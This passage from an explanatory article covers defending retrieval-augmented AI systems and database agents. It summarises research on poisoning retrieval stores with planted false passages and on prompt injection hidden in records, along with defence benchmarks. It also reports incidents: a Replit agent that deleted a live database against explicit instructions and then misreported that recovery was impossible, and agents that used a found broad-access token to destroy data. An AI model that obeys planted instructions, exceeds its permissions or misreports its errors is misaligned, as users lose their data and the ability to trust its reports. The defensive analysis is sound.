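An answer that leads by eight votes to two survives two planted passages, but three would produce a tie. RobustRAG combines answers in more complicated ways but offers the same kind of guarantee. For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove a minimum quality of answer even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, as long as the number of planted passages stays within a limit.

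Voting works well for a web search, where many pages repeat the same fact, but poorly for a register. Only one row holds Alvorin's status, so if that row is false, there are no correct rows to outweigh it.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared several defences on 200 questions, mainly with Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. The system retrieved five passages for each question, and one or five planted texts were in the store. A second model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim. The next table leaves out answers that the judge couldn't classify, and TrustRAG has a range where the comparisons used slightly different questions:

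| Defence, answers that endorsed the false claim | HotpotQA, one planted | HotpotQA, five planted | Natural Questions, one planted | Natural Questions, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to be cautious | 66% | 93% | 64% | 91% |
| KeywordAgg, adapted from RobustRAG | 38% | 71% | 23% | 57% |
| TrustRAG, which filters texts and resolves conflicts | 11–12% | 10–11% | 9% | 3% |

The instruction to be cautious made matters worse. With one planted text, it raised endorsements from 35 to 61 out of 100 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. Perhaps a small model told to distrust its evidence can't identify which part is unreliable. A larger model might respond differently, but an operator would need to test that before relying on it.

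RobustRAG's guarantee assumes that some genuine passages remain, so KeywordAgg's poor results with five planted texts don't contradict it. Similarly, a detector that used search scores caught 59 of 60 affected answers with one planted text but none with five, presumably because nothing stands out when nearly every passage is false.

Many studies of poisoning count an attack as successful if the answer contains the attacker's chosen words, which can mislead. By that measure, the TrustRAG defense didn't help on HotpotQA with one planted text, because the count was 60 answers both with TrustRAG and without it. Dahal and Xiong read the 20 answers in which the words appeared only with TrustRAG. Six endorsed the false claim, and the other 14 mentioned it to question or reject it.

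TrustRAG's good results may not carry over to other attacks. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences. At least 8 used planted texts with a recognisable pattern that came from how the PoisonedRAG researchers built theirs, and another 5 used texts with a different giveaway, such as unusual length. A filter can score well by detecting the pattern without detecting anything false. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the pattern, the share of planted texts that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. A different change, which added no meaning, raised the miss rate of TrustRAG's first stage from 0% to 83% on medical texts. Dahal and Xiong also tested PoisonedRAG's texts, but their version of TrustRAG has a second stage that might catch what the first one misses.

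Twelve of the 21 evaluations also gave no false-alarm rate for the setting a user would run. A low miss rate means little without that number, because a filter that rejects every text has a miss rate of zero.

The newest defence in this group, *GuardRAG* (2026), reports cutting the attack's success rate to between 0% and 8% with GPT-4o and five planted texts, while discarding at most 10% of the genuine evidence. That would be a very good result if it held for planted texts without the usual giveaways. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested seven defences against 13 attacks. According to the summary of its results in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), combining defences worked better than using single ones but left some risk.

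The attack studies may exaggerate the risk. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) points out that most of them use a much simpler search than real products do, and that splitting documents and reranking the results hinder existing attacks. But it also describes an attack designed for those steps, so an operator can't rely on them as a defence.

### Records that contain instructions

Planted text can contain instructions to the model instead of false facts, which researchers call prompt injection. A model receives its own instructions and the retrieved records as one stretch of text, so it may treat a sentence in a record as one of those instructions. For example, a medicine's leaflet could contain a line addressed to the model rather than to patients.

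Zou and colleagues thought prompt injection was a weaker way to plant a false answer than their own method, PoisonedRAG, because the search may not retrieve an instruction that doesn't resemble the user's question, and because earlier studies had detected injected instructions with few false alarms. On the Natural Questions dataset, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 97% of questions, while the rival methods they tested, including prompt injection, succeeded on fewer than 70%.

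That comparison covers only false answers. A false fact can do little more than mislead the reader, but a model that follows an instruction in a record could do anything the system allows. If the model can only read the medicines table and reply to the pharmacist, the worst result is a bad reply. If it can also send e-mail, an instruction in one record might get it to send out the contents of others, and if it can change the table, it might delete rows.

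A filter that looks for suspicious sentences reduces this risk but can miss some of them. Limits on what the model's account may do, such as row-level security, are more dependable because they apply regardless of what the model has read.

### Agents that can change the data

The best-known case of an AI agent damaging a database involved no attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application by describing what he wanted to Replit's AI agent. On the ninth day the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

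Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the application used the same database for testing and live data, and the agent had permission to change it, so the instruction in the prompt was the only safeguard.

The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data. The OECD's entry adds that the agent made up data to cover its error, which neither SaaStr's nor Fortune's account mentions. According to Fortune, the agent also "admitted" to "panicking" when its queries came back empty. That explanation deserves no more trust than the claim about recovery, since the model produced both in the same way. A log of the commands the database had run would be better evidence.

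Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes within days. According to Replit's documentation, each published application now has a live database separate from the development database. The agent can't modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy.

The agent can still alter the live database indirectly. If it deletes a column from the development database, Replit applies the same change to the live database when the user publishes the application. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial run on a copy and waits for approval, so whether the column is safe depends on whether the user reads the warning. The protection also covers only databases that Replit manages.

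In a similar accident in April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose customers include car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page describes it as a Cursor coding agent, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, that was working on a test environment. Railway hosted the database. In Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's computer. The token was valid for the whole account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project.

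The agent sent its command directly to Railway's servers, which deleted the data immediately, and the backups also disappeared from view. A person who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both methods.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security site, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. This time the backups restored only part of the data. Giving a model unrestricted access was still unsafe, even after a year of improvements in the models.

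### Permissions, staged changes and backups

A system that only answers questions has no need to write to the database. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can give it an account that can read one table and do nothing else to it:

```
CREATE ROLE assistant LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON medicines TO assistant;
```

If the model writes a command to delete the table, the database rejects it. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is that an account should have only the permissions its task requires. It would have prevented the Replit deletion, but it would have prevented the PocketOS one only if the powerful token had been stored where the agent couldn't find it.

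Some agents have to change the database. Suppose one maintains the register and has to mark Besotan as withdrawn. Software can run the change provisionally and count the affected rows before making it final. If the model leaves out the medicine's name, the command marks all four medicines as withdrawn, and a rule that limits each change to one row cancels it. The rule would still allow the change if the model named Alvorin by mistake. To catch that error, a person needs to see the old and new values side by side and approve them, which staged changes make possible.

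| Safeguard | What it depends on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that says to distrust doubtful sources | The model | The model may endorse more false claims, as Llama-3-8B did |
| A prompt that forbids changes | The model | The agent may make them anyway, as Replit's did |
| A filter for planted texts | Software or a model that estimates what is suspicious | New kinds of text may pass |
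| A condition on status and date of last check | The database | The fields may be wrong |
| A read-only account | The database | The agent may find another login |
| Staged changes | Software holds the change and a person approves it | The person may not read it |
| Delayed deletion | The database host | Nobody may notice in time |
| Backups | Separate storage | Changes since the last backup are lost |

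Backups protect the data only if the account that can delete the database can't also delete the backups. Restoring a backup can also do damage, because it replaces newer data with older data. Replit's recovery page makes users type "restore" to confirm, and Replit keeps the replaced data in case the user chose the wrong backup.

People notice a missing database quickly, but they may not notice if an agent changes Corvelin's approval year from 2018 to 2008. That change would add Corvelin to the answer to the standing question, and after a few weeks every recent backup would contain the wrong year. To find and reverse it, the regulator needs a log that the agent can't write to, which records the old value, the new value, the time and the account responsible for each edit.
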